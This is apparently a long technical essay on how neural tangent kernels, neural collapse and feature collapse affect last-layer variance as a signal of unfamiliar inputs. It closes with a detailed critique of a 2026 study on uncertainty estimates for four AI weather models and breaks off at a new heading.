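In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in networks that predict numbers. The last-layer features collapse to as many directions as the network has outputs, and the output weights span the same directions. They found this on six datasets covering simulated robots, simulated driving and estimating age from photographs of faces. In one robot network with 256 last-layer activations and three outputs, nearly all the variation in the features was in three directions after a short period of training.

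With a single output, the features of all the training inputs lie close to a line, and the position along the line determines the prediction. If an unfamiliar input's features lie on the line too, its variance depends only on its predicted value. A network that estimates ages might map a photograph of a dog to the point on the line for age 35. The photograph would have the same variance as one of a 35-year-old's face, and no other score computed from these features could separate the two, because their feature vectors are identical. But if the dog photograph's features lie off the line, the variance is high, as it is for a classifier.

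Weight decay plays a large part in this. Andriopoulos and colleagues observed no collapse without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. They obtained the same result in a simplified mathematical model that treats the last-layer features as free variables. The model does not include the inputs, so it can explain why the training features collapse but not where the features of an unfamiliar input will lie.

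### Alignment of the tangent kernel with the labels

The full tangent kernel also becomes more concentrated during training. Seleznova and colleagues model it with three values for each output: the largest for an input with itself, a smaller one for two inputs in the same class, and the smallest for two inputs in different classes. The kernel matrix then has only three distinct eigenvalues. For example, with 10 classes of 100 inputs and kernel values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, one eigenvalue is 140.5, nine are 40.5 and the other 990 are 0.5.

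| Features | Number of large eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Last layer, classifier with C classes, centred | C − 1 |
| Last layer, regression | One per output |
| Full gradient, classifier with C classes | C per output, or C − 1 if centred |

A few large eigenvalues do not necessarily mean a low effective rank. In the example, the ten largest add up to only 50.5% of the total, and reaching 99% takes the largest 980.

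Measurements on real networks show even more concentration. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) trained the convolutional network VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and computed the centred tangent kernel for batches of 100 images. The network had ten outputs, so each matrix had 1,000 eigenvalues, and the 40 largest came to account for more than 70% of the total. In the three-value model, 90 eigenvalues would be equally large, so 40 could account for at most 44%. Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge that kernel values in real networks vary far more than their model allows.

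Baratin and colleagues define the effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum, which gives about 2.2 for the sheet-like cloud. Early in training, the effective rank fell to less than 10% of its initial value. At a lower learning rate, it fell less and settled about three times as high. The spectra for training and test images were very similar, so the concentration also occurred on images not used in training.

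As the spectrum became concentrated, the kernel also became more aligned with the labels. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) models the trained kernel as the initial kernel plus a multiple of yyᵀ, where y is the vector of labels. The added term strengthens the kernel in the direction of y. The learning rate seems to affect this alignment, since *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that higher learning rates shift more of the labels' weight onto the leading eigenvectors.

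Other results suggest that concentration and alignment are partly separate. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) finds that labels have small, often negligible, components in the directions with small eigenvalues throughout training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) varied the amount of training data and found that label alignment barely changed while the leading eigenvectors rotated. It concluded that the changes in effective rank it observed did not seem related to alignment.

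Alignment alone causes shrinkage in the directions that predict the labels. This is appropriate for familiar inputs, and it leaves the ranking intact for unfamiliar inputs with components in the flat directions. The risk comes from unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones only along the label directions. Because the labels have almost no component in the flat directions, fitting them does little to make unfamiliar inputs stand out there.

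### When training barely changes the spectrum

Wang, Engel and colleagues show in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* that the optimiser and learning rate can determine whether the spectrum changes at all. They used four ways to train the same network, which had one hidden layer of 1,500 units, on 2,000 synthetic examples. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the error of regression with the network's initial tangent kernel.

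| Training | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | Nearly unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Nearly unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22.0 | One eigenvalue far above the rest | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Many large eigenvalues (a heavy tail) | 0.211 |
| Fixed initial kernel | – | Unchanged | 0.319 |

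The networks whose spectra hardly changed made worse predictions than the other networks and even the fixed kernel. Wang and colleagues also prove that the bulk of the spectrum stays the same under gradient descent if the network is wide enough, although a few eigenvalues may separate from the rest.

The infinite-width kernel does not reproduce neural collapse either. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, measure collapse as the ratio of within-class to between-class variation. For Gaussian data and a network with one hidden layer, they prove that the features of the infinite-width tangent kernel are no more collapsed than those of the NNGP kernel, which describes the network before training. Neural collapse therefore seems to depend on the feature learning that this limit leaves out.

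Even before truncation, a single eigenvalue can make up much of the kernel's spectrum. In *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2023) define the effective rank as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. They show that for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and ReLU activations (the function max(0, z)), the effective rank before training is at most about 2.3, however many inputs there are. The large eigenvalue comes mainly from a constant that the kernel adds to every pair of inputs. Once they subtract this constant, the effective rank is at most a small multiple of the raw inputs' effective rank. This multiple is about 1.7 based on the coefficients they list, although their text gives 1.3.

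Keeping the network close to its starting weights to prevent concentration would therefore be a mistake, because the spectrum may be concentrated anyway and the predictions are likely to be worse.

### Feature collapse

In neural collapse, training examples of the same class have almost the same features. Feature collapse occurs when an unfamiliar input has the same features as familiar ones. If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), they also have the same kernel value with every input. Every formula based on the kernel then gives them the same variance, whatever the noise variance or scaling factor.

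van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this problem in deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with a GP on its features. The training objective has one term for the fit to the data and one that penalises complexity. Once the fit has converged, what remains is mainly the penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix plus noise. For two training inputs with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 if their kernel value is 0 and −3.9 if it is 1. The objective therefore rewards the network for moving the features of different training inputs together.

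The determinant contains only training inputs, so this argument explains why their features merge but doesn't prove that an unfamiliar input's features must merge with them. That can happen, as it did in an illustration with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated area landed on top of one of the clusters.

Ordinary training can have the same effect without a GP. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on photographs of dogs. In a two-dimensional projection, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and a Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required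 the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much of this overlap no score could remove. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1 when the unfamiliar images came from a set chosen to resemble ImageNet. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers. A kernel variance is a quadratic function of the features, so it could in principle separate a familiar cluster from unfamiliar inputs surrounding it, which no linear classifier can do.

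#### Differences that irrelevant directions obscure

Features can also contain the relevant difference but give it too little weight. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading principal components of the familiar and unfamiliar features combined, and chose the number of components that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet models. But the best components for one set of unfamiliar images often did worse on others, so we can't choose them reliably without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

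In another experiment, they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight on the flat directions. This worsened the fit to the familiar features but steadily improved detection of unfamiliar images. Increasing s² in the variance formula has a similar effect, since it moves ΦᵀΦ + s²I towards a multiple of the identity. Flat directions can therefore contain irrelevant variation as well as useful evidence of unfamiliarity. Changing s² after training can partly restore the ranking of unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but finding a good value may require examples of unfamiliar inputs.

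#### Sensitivity constraints during training

Around 2020, several methods tried to prevent feature collapse by constraining the network during training. They required the distance between two feature vectors to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

L‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ U‖x − x′‖

The lower bound L makes the features sensitive to changes in the input, so distinct inputs can't have the same features. The upper bound U keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to impose these bounds. A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to implement but can make training unstable. Invertible networks can guarantee both bounds but need much more memory. They chose the third way, which combines spectral normalisation (a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input) with residual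 connections (which add a layer's input to its output).

The table shows their results for two deep kernel methods, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones.

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

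The improvement is large, but the architecture also changed, from VGG-19 to a wide residual network, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the constraint. The unconstrained methods differ greatly from each other even though they use the same architecture, so how the GP was trained on the features also mattered.

A more basic limitation is that the constraint preserves distances between raw inputs, and van Amersfoort and colleagues use a deep network precisely because such distances mean little for images. Two photographs of cats may differ in as many pixels as a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and the constraint doesn't require the dog to be any farther away in feature space. Li and colleagues later pointed out that sensitivity to every change also conflicts with good generalisation, because developers design architectures to ignore harmless changes,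 such as a shift in an object's position. Their measurements used standard networks, so they don't test the constraint directly.

#### What earlier layers can recover

A constraint applied during training can't help a network that is already trained, but gradients with respect to the parameters of earlier layers may still distinguish inputs whose last-layer features are the same.

The network f(x) = a·max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with a = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, has two input features and one hidden unit. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) both produce an activation of 1, so their last-layer variances are equal. Their full gradients with respect to (a, w₁, w₂) are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 10). If x₂ was zero at every known input, the data contain no information about w₂, and w₂ alone contributes 100 to the second input's variance. The full tangent kernel therefore restores the ranking here, but it would not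 if the earlier layers had also discarded the difference.

### More data and smaller variances

For inputs from a fixed distribution, each eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of known inputs n. If μ_j is the average squared component of the known inputs along direction j, then λ_j is about nμ_j, and the variance is

v(x) ≈ Σ_j c_j² s²/(nμ_j + s²)

When nμ_j is much larger than s² in every direction, the variance is approximately (s²/n) Σ_j c_j²/μ_j. It therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n at every input, and the ratios between variances at different inputs approach fixed values.

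The following table applies this to the longest and flattest directions of the sheet-like cloud, which have average squared components of 0.6 and 0.004. The familiar input has a component of 1 along the longest direction, the unfamiliar input has a component of 1 along the flattest, and s² = 1.

| Known inputs | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ratio | Ratio after adding s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
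| 100 | 0.016 | 0.71 | 44 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00017 | 0.024 | 146 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000017 | 0.00025 | 150 | 1.0002 |

More data shrink the variance at both familiar and unfamiliar inputs but increase the ratio between them, at least until it levels off. The two variances look alike only if we add the noise variance to each.

This calculation applies mainly to the last layer, which usually has far fewer features than there are known inputs. But if a network has ten million parameters, the gradients of 50,000 inputs with respect to all of them span at most 50,000 directions, and every other direction keeps its full prior variance.

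#### Does epistemic uncertainty become useless with enough data?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things. With unlimited familiar data, the model becomes certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty goes to zero for every input. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, no input could then be unfamiliar, which is absurd. They conclude that methods based on epistemic uncertainty get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate.

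To illustrate this, they fitted a linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks to features from a ResNet-18 and applied a last-layer Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the distribution over the weights narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened towards that of a classifier with a single set of weights.

This experiment scored each input by its highest class probability after averaging over the weights, rather than by its variance, and that probability also depends on the mean logit. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar input both have a mean logit of 3 in a two-class problem, with logit variances of 0.1 and 10. Under the probit approximation, their confidences are 0.950 and 0.794. If a thousand times more data reduce the variances to 0.0001 and 0.01, the confidences become 0.9526 and 0.9523. The unfamiliar input still has 100 times the variance, but a slight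 difference in the mean logits would now be enough to reverse the order of the confidences.

The experiment therefore shows that the variance stops affecting confidence, but not that it stops ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. This can still be a serious problem in practice, because confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues found that a confidence threshold accepting 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

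The theoretical argument has a similar gap because it assumes a fixed variance threshold. A threshold set at, say, the 95th percentile of the variances of held-out familiar inputs shrinks along with those variances. The argument is right in the limit, where the variances are exactly zero and cannot rank inputs, but no finite dataset reaches that limit.

van Amersfoort and colleagues show the same effect in a regression plot. They compared 1,000 and 1,000,000 training points for a GP approximated with random features, which have the variance starvation described earlier. With the larger set, the interval in a gap between the data looked as narrow as the intervals where there were data. Such a plot shows absolute widths, so it can't reveal whether the ratio between two very small variances has survived. By contrast, a GP with a stationary kernel, one that depends only on the difference between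 two feature vectors, kept a wide interval in the gap.

More diverse training data can improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs by giving the network new features, whereas more data of the same kind mainly reduces uncertainty about the features it already has. Among 54 models that Li and colleagues tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally also separated unfamiliar images better, and pretraining on more diverse images helped the strongest models. Part of this gain came from pretraining data that included images like the supposedly unfamiliar ones.

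More data by itself shrinks the epistemic variance, but this reduces the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only when we add noise or convert the variance into a class probability. Ranking inputs by the epistemic variance alone avoids both steps.

### Short feature vectors

The posterior variance never exceeds the prior variance, so an unfamiliar input with a short enough feature vector has a low posterior variance even if the data contain no information about the vector's direction.

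The network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·max(0, wx), gives an extreme example. With a = 2 and w = 1, the hidden unit is off at every negative input, so the gradients with respect to a and w are both zero. If the network was trained only on positive inputs, its variance is zero at all negative inputs, including those farthest from the data. The variance therefore can't rank negative inputs by how unfamiliar they are, whether it is computed from the full tangent kernel or the last-layer kernel.

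How the features are prepared makes a difference. The table gives the last-layer variance with s² = 1 and known inputs at 1, 2 and 3.

| Last-layer features | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Any negative x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Activation and a 1 for the bias | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Activation minus its mean | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Appending a 1 raises the variance at negative inputs, but only to that of the familiar input 3. Subtracting the mean restores the correct order, because a feature vector of zero is far from the mean of the familiar ones. But centring can fail in a classifier with neural collapse, where the overall mean lies between the classes. An unfamiliar input with features near that mean has centred features close to zero, so its variance is also close to zero.

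The same problem can arise in deeper networks. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every input value halves the last-layer activations and reduces the prior variance to a quarter. A faint version of an image would therefore have lower variance than the original, even if all the training images had strong contrast.

Training may widen such differences in length. In Baratin and colleagues' experiment, the average eigenvalue of the tangent kernel grew more than a hundredfold by the time the network classified every training image correctly. It is proportional to the mean squared length of the centred gradients, so they became more than ten times as long. If gradients at unfamiliar inputs grow less, familiar inputs start with a higher prior variance. The measurements used training and test images from the same dataset, so they don't show whether gradients grow less at unfamiliar inputs.

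Dividing every feature vector by its length or applying a stationary kernel to the features gives all inputs the same prior variance. Either change is possible after training and removes the direct effect of length. But normalisation also discards the information in the length, which hurts detection if unfamiliar inputs have unusually long feature vectors. It can't help when a feature vector is exactly zero, since a zero vector has no direction. A stationary kernel can still use the distance between zero and the familiar features.

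## What did the test on four weather models show?

In a study that appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, Miñoza and colleagues computed a last-layer variance for four large weather models without retraining them. They reported about 90% coverage for all four and narrower intervals than a standard alternative. They also reported that the variance collapsed at high rank in one model. Separate calculations from the published numbers support much less than the study claims.

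### The models, the features and the dates

Each model predicts a later state of the global atmosphere from the current one. Feeding that prediction back into the model extends the forecast. The study covers 17 variables, such as temperature and sea-level pressure, at six lead times from 6 to 120 hours.

| Model | Developer | Architecture | Pooled features | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNetV2 | NVIDIA | Spherical Fourier operator | Six statistics for each of 256 channels | 1,536 |
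| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | Swin Transformer | Global mean of each predicted variable | 69 |
| Aurora | Microsoft | Swin Transformer with Perceiver decoder | Mean decoder activations | 65 |
| AIFS | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | Graph network with transformer | Mean activations of the last graph layer | 1,024 |

Only FourCastNetV2 uses the six statistics, and the other three models use plain averages. Pangu-Weather's features are averages of the forecast itself rather than of a hidden layer.

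After pooling, each forecast has a single feature vector for the whole planet. The last-layer variance is then the same for every variable apart from a scaling factor, so at a given rank the coefficient of variation shouldn't depend on the variable. *NTK UQ Weather Models*, the study's project page, lists equal values for temperature and sea-level pressure in AIFS and Aurora. But for Pangu-Weather, one method gives 1.81 for temperature and 0.09 for pressure. This difference must come from something other than scaling, such as different ranks or the numerical instability the study reports for this model.

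A pooled vector also contains no locations, because averaging over the globe removes local structure. Yet the study includes a map on which AIFS's uncertainty follows Typhoon Odette near the Philippines, and it describes the model's features as preserving local structure. The map must therefore have used a step or features that the study doesn't describe.

The dates come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, which listed 206 relevant events for 2021, including 136 floods and 63 storms. Starting each forecast three days before an event gave 100 distinct dates. The test compared the forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. None of the four models was trained on data from 2021.

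All 100 dates precede a disaster, so none can serve as a routine control. The study reports a σ for sea-level pressure above 1,000 pascals for Typhoon Rai (also called Odette) and below 500 for routine mid-latitude conditions, but it gives no AUROC for labelled examples of the two. The choice of dates also works against the stated aim, because a kernel variance is low near the calibration data, and here those data are disaster dates. This makes an approaching storm a familiar input, and the variance might be higher for a quiet week.

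### What happens as the rank grows

The method truncates only the correction, so it keeps the full prior variance P and adds a noise variance s². According to the study's variance-collapse proposition, if s² is zero, the variance goes to zero as k approaches the rank of the features. The study bases its rule of keeping the correction ratio R_k below 0.9 on this result.

The proof of the zero-noise case requires at least as many dates as features. Pangu-Weather and Aurora meet this condition, but FourCastNetV2 does not, because it has 1,536 features and only 100 known dates. Those dates span at most 100 dimensions of the feature space, so a new date can have a component in the more than 1,400 remaining dimensions, and the variance includes that component in full. Yet the study reports R_k at different ranks only for FourCastNetV2.

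The next table compares those ratios with two invented spectra. The last two columns give the share of the eigenvalue sum in the top k directions, first for 99 equal eigenvalues and then for 99 eigenvalues that fall as 1/j².

| k | Reported R_k | Share, equal eigenvalues | Share, steep spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 12% | 10% | 95% |
| 20 | 24% | 20% | 98% |
| 50 | 53% | 51% | 99% |
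| 100 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The reported ratios rise almost in proportion to k, as they would if the eigenvalues were nearly equal, but the study presents them as evidence of a steep spectrum.

The difference is too large to be a matter of interpretation, at least if the ratios are averages over the calibration dates. The average squared component of those dates along direction j is λ_j/n, so the average correction, as a fraction of the average prior variance, can't exceed the top k directions' share of the eigenvalue sum. s² is the mean of the dropped eigenvalues, and *A Dual Formulation for Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that it never exceeds the smallest kept eigenvalue. Each kept direction therefore loses at least half of its prior variance, so for k up to 50 the fraction is at least half of the top k directions' share. An R_10 of 12% means that the top ten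 directions hold between 12% and 24% of the total, whereas the study reports that two to ten directions reach 99% in this architecture.

One possible explanation is that the ratios come from whitened features. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains that whitening rescales the data so that the variance is the same along every dimension. One of the study's two decompositions starts with this step. In that case, the ratio would grow in proportion to k whatever the original spectrum looked like.

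Sample size explains the drop at k = 100 more simply than the architecture does. After centring, 100 feature vectors vary in at most 99 directions, so k = 100 covers all of them. At that rank, a calibration date has no residual in any model, and its variance stays above zero only because of the noise. The same table for AIFS, which has 1,024 features and supposedly tolerates full rank, would show whether FourCastNetV2 is unusual.

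The study also does not show that discrimination gets worse as k grows. It reports correlations and coefficients of variation only at selected ranks, and neither at k = 100. It supports its threshold of 0.9 by saying that "collapse" occurs at a ratio of 0.92, but the only sign of collapse there is the ratio itself. The study has no measurements between ranks 50 and 100, so its data would fit any threshold from 0.53 to 0.92.

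The recommended k ≤ 10 for FourCastNetV2 keeps R_k low because it subtracts little of the prior variance. At k = 10, an average of 88% of that variance remains, so before the noise is added, the score is mostly the squared distance between a date's features and the mean features over the 100 dates. That distance alone corresponds to k = 0. It needs no eigenvectors and passes the 0.9 test with a ratio of zero, but the study doesn't include it as a baseline.

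The 0.9 rule also conflicts with the study's other heuristic of keeping 99% of the eigenvalue sum. If ten directions held 99% of the sum, the remaining 1% would be spread over about 89 others. The noise would then be tiny, and the average R_k would be close to 0.99.

### A noise variance taken from the features

The study's noise estimate has the same form as one from probabilistic principal component analysis, a model in which data vary along a few main directions and scatter equally in all the others. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) gives the most likely value of that scatter as the average of the discarded eigenvalues. That average describes the feature vectors, while the s² in a GP is the noise in the outcomes, such as measured temperatures, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree.

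*On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis* (2013) reports that, even when used for its original purpose, the estimate seriously underestimates the scatter when the number of dimensions is large compared with the sample size. FourCastNetV2 has about 15 features per date. The study's eigenvalues are also sums over the dates rather than averages, which makes its estimate about 100 times as large with 100 dates.

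At k = 100 no variation is left over, so the rule uses the mean of the kept eigenvalues instead. That mean is the eigenvalue sum divided by 100, which equals the average prior variance, P. Under the published formula, the kernel then contributes about 0.08P to the total variance and the noise contributes 1.00P, so the total hasn't become small. Any loss of contrast would come mainly from the constant noise term, which is more than 12 times as large as the part that varies between dates.

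The reported 92% doesn't fit this fallback either. If the top ten directions hold at most about 25% of the eigenvalue sum, no later direction can hold more than 2.5%. With the noise at 1% of the sum, the correction removes at most 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the prior variance in each later direction, so R_100 would be below 80%. Either the ratios are not averages over the calibration dates, or the calculation used a different noise value.

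### Architecture and spectrum

The study attributes differences between the models to how fast their eigenvalues fall. It proves that if the jth eigenvalue is at most Cj^(−β), with β above 1, the effective rank has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of features. According to the study, Fourier operators, which represent the atmosphere as smooth waves around the globe, should produce such decay.

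The result is correct, but whether it implies a low rank depends on β. Reaching 99% of the sum takes about 61 directions if the eigenvalues fall exactly as 1/j², but only six if they fall as 1/j³. The study doesn't report β for FourCastNetV2 and cites the growth of R_k instead.

For attention-based models, the features are weighted averages of a set of value vectors. The study shows that the features' covariance has full rank under certain conditions, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that the variation is spread across all the directions. The sheet-like cloud also has full rank, yet two directions hold 98% of its variation. AIFS and Aurora do have less concentrated spectra than Pangu-Weather, with 27–29% of the total in the first direction, but this is a measured result, not a consequence of attention.

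Pangu-Weather is also a transformer, and its first direction holds 99.6%. Miñoza and colleagues attribute this to global averaging and conclude that the pooling can matter more than the architecture. The units may also contribute, because Pangu-Weather's features are predicted physical quantities, and pressure in pascals varies by far larger numbers than temperature in kelvins. Unless the method first standardises the variables, the one with the largest numbers will dominate the spectrum.

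### Two ways to choose directions

The study compares two methods of choosing the k directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the eigendirections, ordered by how much the features vary along them. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the features are as statistically independent as possible, which in practice means directions whose distributions are far from Gaussian. The argument for ICA is that storms produce rare, extreme values, so a direction that reflects storms may account for little of the total variation. SVD would leave out such a direction, but ICA could pick it up.

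The table, from *NTK UQ Weather Models*, gives each method's results at the rank the study selected for it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises both inaccurate forecasts and unsuitable error bars, so lower is better. The last column gives the coefficient of variation for temperature at 6 hours.

| Model | Method | k | Coverage | Mean σ | CRPS | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
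| AIFS | ICA | 7 | 90.6% | 168.9 | 129.8 | 0.27 |
| AIFS | SVD | 50 | 90.9% | 144.8 | 133.5 | 0.05 |
| Aurora | ICA | 50 | 90.1% | 602.1 | 701.4 | 0.09 |
| Aurora | SVD | 2 | 58.1% | 11.8 | 935.2 | 0.10 |
| FourCastNetV2 | ICA | 3 | 89.5% | 103.2 | 61.5 | 0.31 |
| FourCastNetV2 | SVD | 1 | 89.5% | 66.3 | 64.5 | 0.06 |
| Pangu-Weather | ICA | 40 | 68.4% | 1,706 | 20,133 | 1.81 |
| Pangu-Weather | SVD | 40 | 91.1% | 35,529 | 14,361 | 0.49 |

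According to the study's text, ICA reaches the required coverage for three models and SVD for only two, but the table shows three for each method. ICA's error bars vary about five times as much as SVD's in AIFS and FourCastNetV2, but not in Aurora. The rank k also differs between the methods, so it could explain part of this effect. Variation alone also doesn't show that harder forecasts get larger error bars.

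These figures are more likely to be averages over variables with different units than temperatures two metres above the ground, which is how the project page labels them. A mean σ of 168.9 kelvins would be absurd, and elsewhere the study gives values of 2 to 4 kelvins for the same model. Variables with large values would dominate such averages, so the CRPS differences of 3% for AIFS and 5% for FourCastNetV2 would be weak evidence for ICA.

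The study also proposes using SVD with a low rank if the spectrum is concentrated and ICA if it is spread out. It reports that this rule picks the better method for all four models. FourCastNetV2 is its main example of a concentrated spectrum, so the rule should pick SVD, but ICA has the lower CRPS. If the better method is instead the one with narrower intervals, the rule is right for FourCastNetV2 but wrong for AIFS, where it picks ICA although SVD's intervals are narrower. If FourCastNetV2's measured spectrum were spread out, as the R_k values suggest, the rule would correctly pick ICA, but the explanation of the model's collapse would be wrong.

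The argument for ICA has a further problem, because this formula subtracts the directions it keeps. A storm direction that SVD leaves out retains its full prior variance, which raises the variance of storms. If ICA places that direction among the top k, the correction lowers that variance.

The meaning of "top k" is also unclear for ICA. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) notes that ICA can't identify the components' variances or order, so there are no eigenvalues to rank them by. The formula also relies on the directions being at right angles in the original feature space, which ICA doesn't guarantee. Suppose the centred features are (1, 0.5) and the two directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both components equal 1, so with little noise the correction is close to 2. Subtracting it from the prior variance of 1.25 gives a negative variance. Miñoza and colleagues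 say that both methods' components go into the same formula, but for ICA the result is not in general the posterior variance of the last-layer kernel. It could still be a useful score, but it would need its own justification.

### Coverage and a scale of 10,000

The method multiplies σ by a constant α, which a binary search adjusts until coverage is within one percentage point of 90%. For temperature, the reported coverage is between 89% and 91% for every model at every lead time (24 values).

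Such agreement is suspicious for held-out data. If the true coverage were 90%, the coverage measured on 100 independent dates would fall between 89% and 91% only about 38% of the time. The reported range matches the tolerance of the search, which suggests that coverage was measured on the same dates used to set α. The study describes its evaluation as using 100 held-out dates, but it has only 100 distinct dates and describes them as calibration data.

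The study also derives a lower limit of 77.8% on the true coverage, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the 100 dates are independent, although the study acknowledges that weather on nearby days is correlated. If the dates carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the limit would be about 66%.

For FourCastNetV2 at k = 100, the study reports an α of 10,000 and presents it as compensation for the collapse, but the search range ends at 100. One explanation is that the search stopped at its upper limit and the study reports the factor for the variance (100² = 10,000) rather than for σ. The same limit could explain why coverage is only 58.1% for Aurora with SVD, since an unlimited search would have continued to widen the intervals.

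The collapse can't explain a factor of this size. Between k = 10 and k = 100, the remaining share of the prior variance falls from 88% to 8%, which reduces σ by a factor of 3.3 before noise. Much of the rest may come from a difference in units, because distances between activations have no fixed relation to kelvins or pascals.

### The comparison with conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the interval width from the errors on a calibration set. In its simplest form, every input gets the same half-width q, which is roughly the 90th percentile of the absolute errors. The study applied this version to the same 100 dates, with 80 for calibration and 20 for testing, and reported that the kernel intervals were 31–37% narrower in representative cases. The kernel method had the lower σ in 230 of the 284 valid comparisons.

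SVD gives the narrowest intervals, and its error bars hardly vary. For sea-level pressure in FourCastNetV2 at 6 hours, the coefficient of variation of their widths is 0.00. Two methods that both use a constant width and cover 90% of the same errors must have nearly equal widths, so one can't be a third narrower than the other.

A likely explanation is that the comparison is between σ and q. A 90% interval extends 1.645σ to either side, so σ would be 39% smaller than q even if the two intervals were identical. The next table converts σ to a half-width, assuming the conformal figures are already half-widths.

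| Variable, model and lead time | σ, SVD | 1.645σ | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, AIFS, 24 h | 1.98 | 3.26 | 2.86 |
| Temperature, AIFS, 120 h | 3.02 | 4.97 | 4.87 |
| Temperature, FourCastNetV2, 24 h | 1.55 | 2.55 | 2.33 |
| Temperature, FourCastNetV2, 120 h | 2.44 | 4.01 | 3.84 |
| Pressure, AIFS, 24 h | 524 | 863 | 776 |
| Pressure, AIFS, 120 h | 749 | 1,233 | 1,236 |
| Pressure, FourCastNetV2, 24 h | 140 | 231 | 211 |

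On this reading, the kernel intervals range from about the same width to 14% wider. Checking the code would settle this, but the close match in all seven rows makes a difference in units more plausible than a real gain. The test sets also seem to differ. The conformal coverages are all multiples of 5%, as they must be with 20 test dates, but the kernel method's coverages include 89% and 91%, which require more dates.

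Conformal intervals can adapt to the input, contrary to the study's other claim, which is true only of the simplest version. Angelopoulos and Bates's *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which the study cites, describes a version that divides each error by any measure of uncertainty u(x), takes the quantile of these ratios and multiplies it by u(x) for a new input. The intervals are then wider where u(x) is larger, and the coverage guarantee still holds.

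The kernel's σ can serve as u(x). Kim, Choi and colleagues do nearly this in *CLAPS* (2025), using a last-layer Laplace variance. Their network also learns a noise variance for each input. They add this to the last-layer variance and also use it to give noisy training examples less weight. They report coverage close to the target and modestly more efficient intervals than with the learned noise alone. The advantage shrinks as the data increase, because the last-layer term goes to zero.

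The search for α is already close to this conformal procedure. It scales σ so that the intervals cover 90% of the calibration errors. With 100 calibration dates, that means using roughly the 90th smallest ratio |error|/σ, whereas the conformal version would use the 91st. This change guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the calibration dates and the new date are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Correlated weather makes this assumption less plausible, as does applying intervals calibrated on disaster dates to ordinary ones.

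### Do larger variances go with larger errors?

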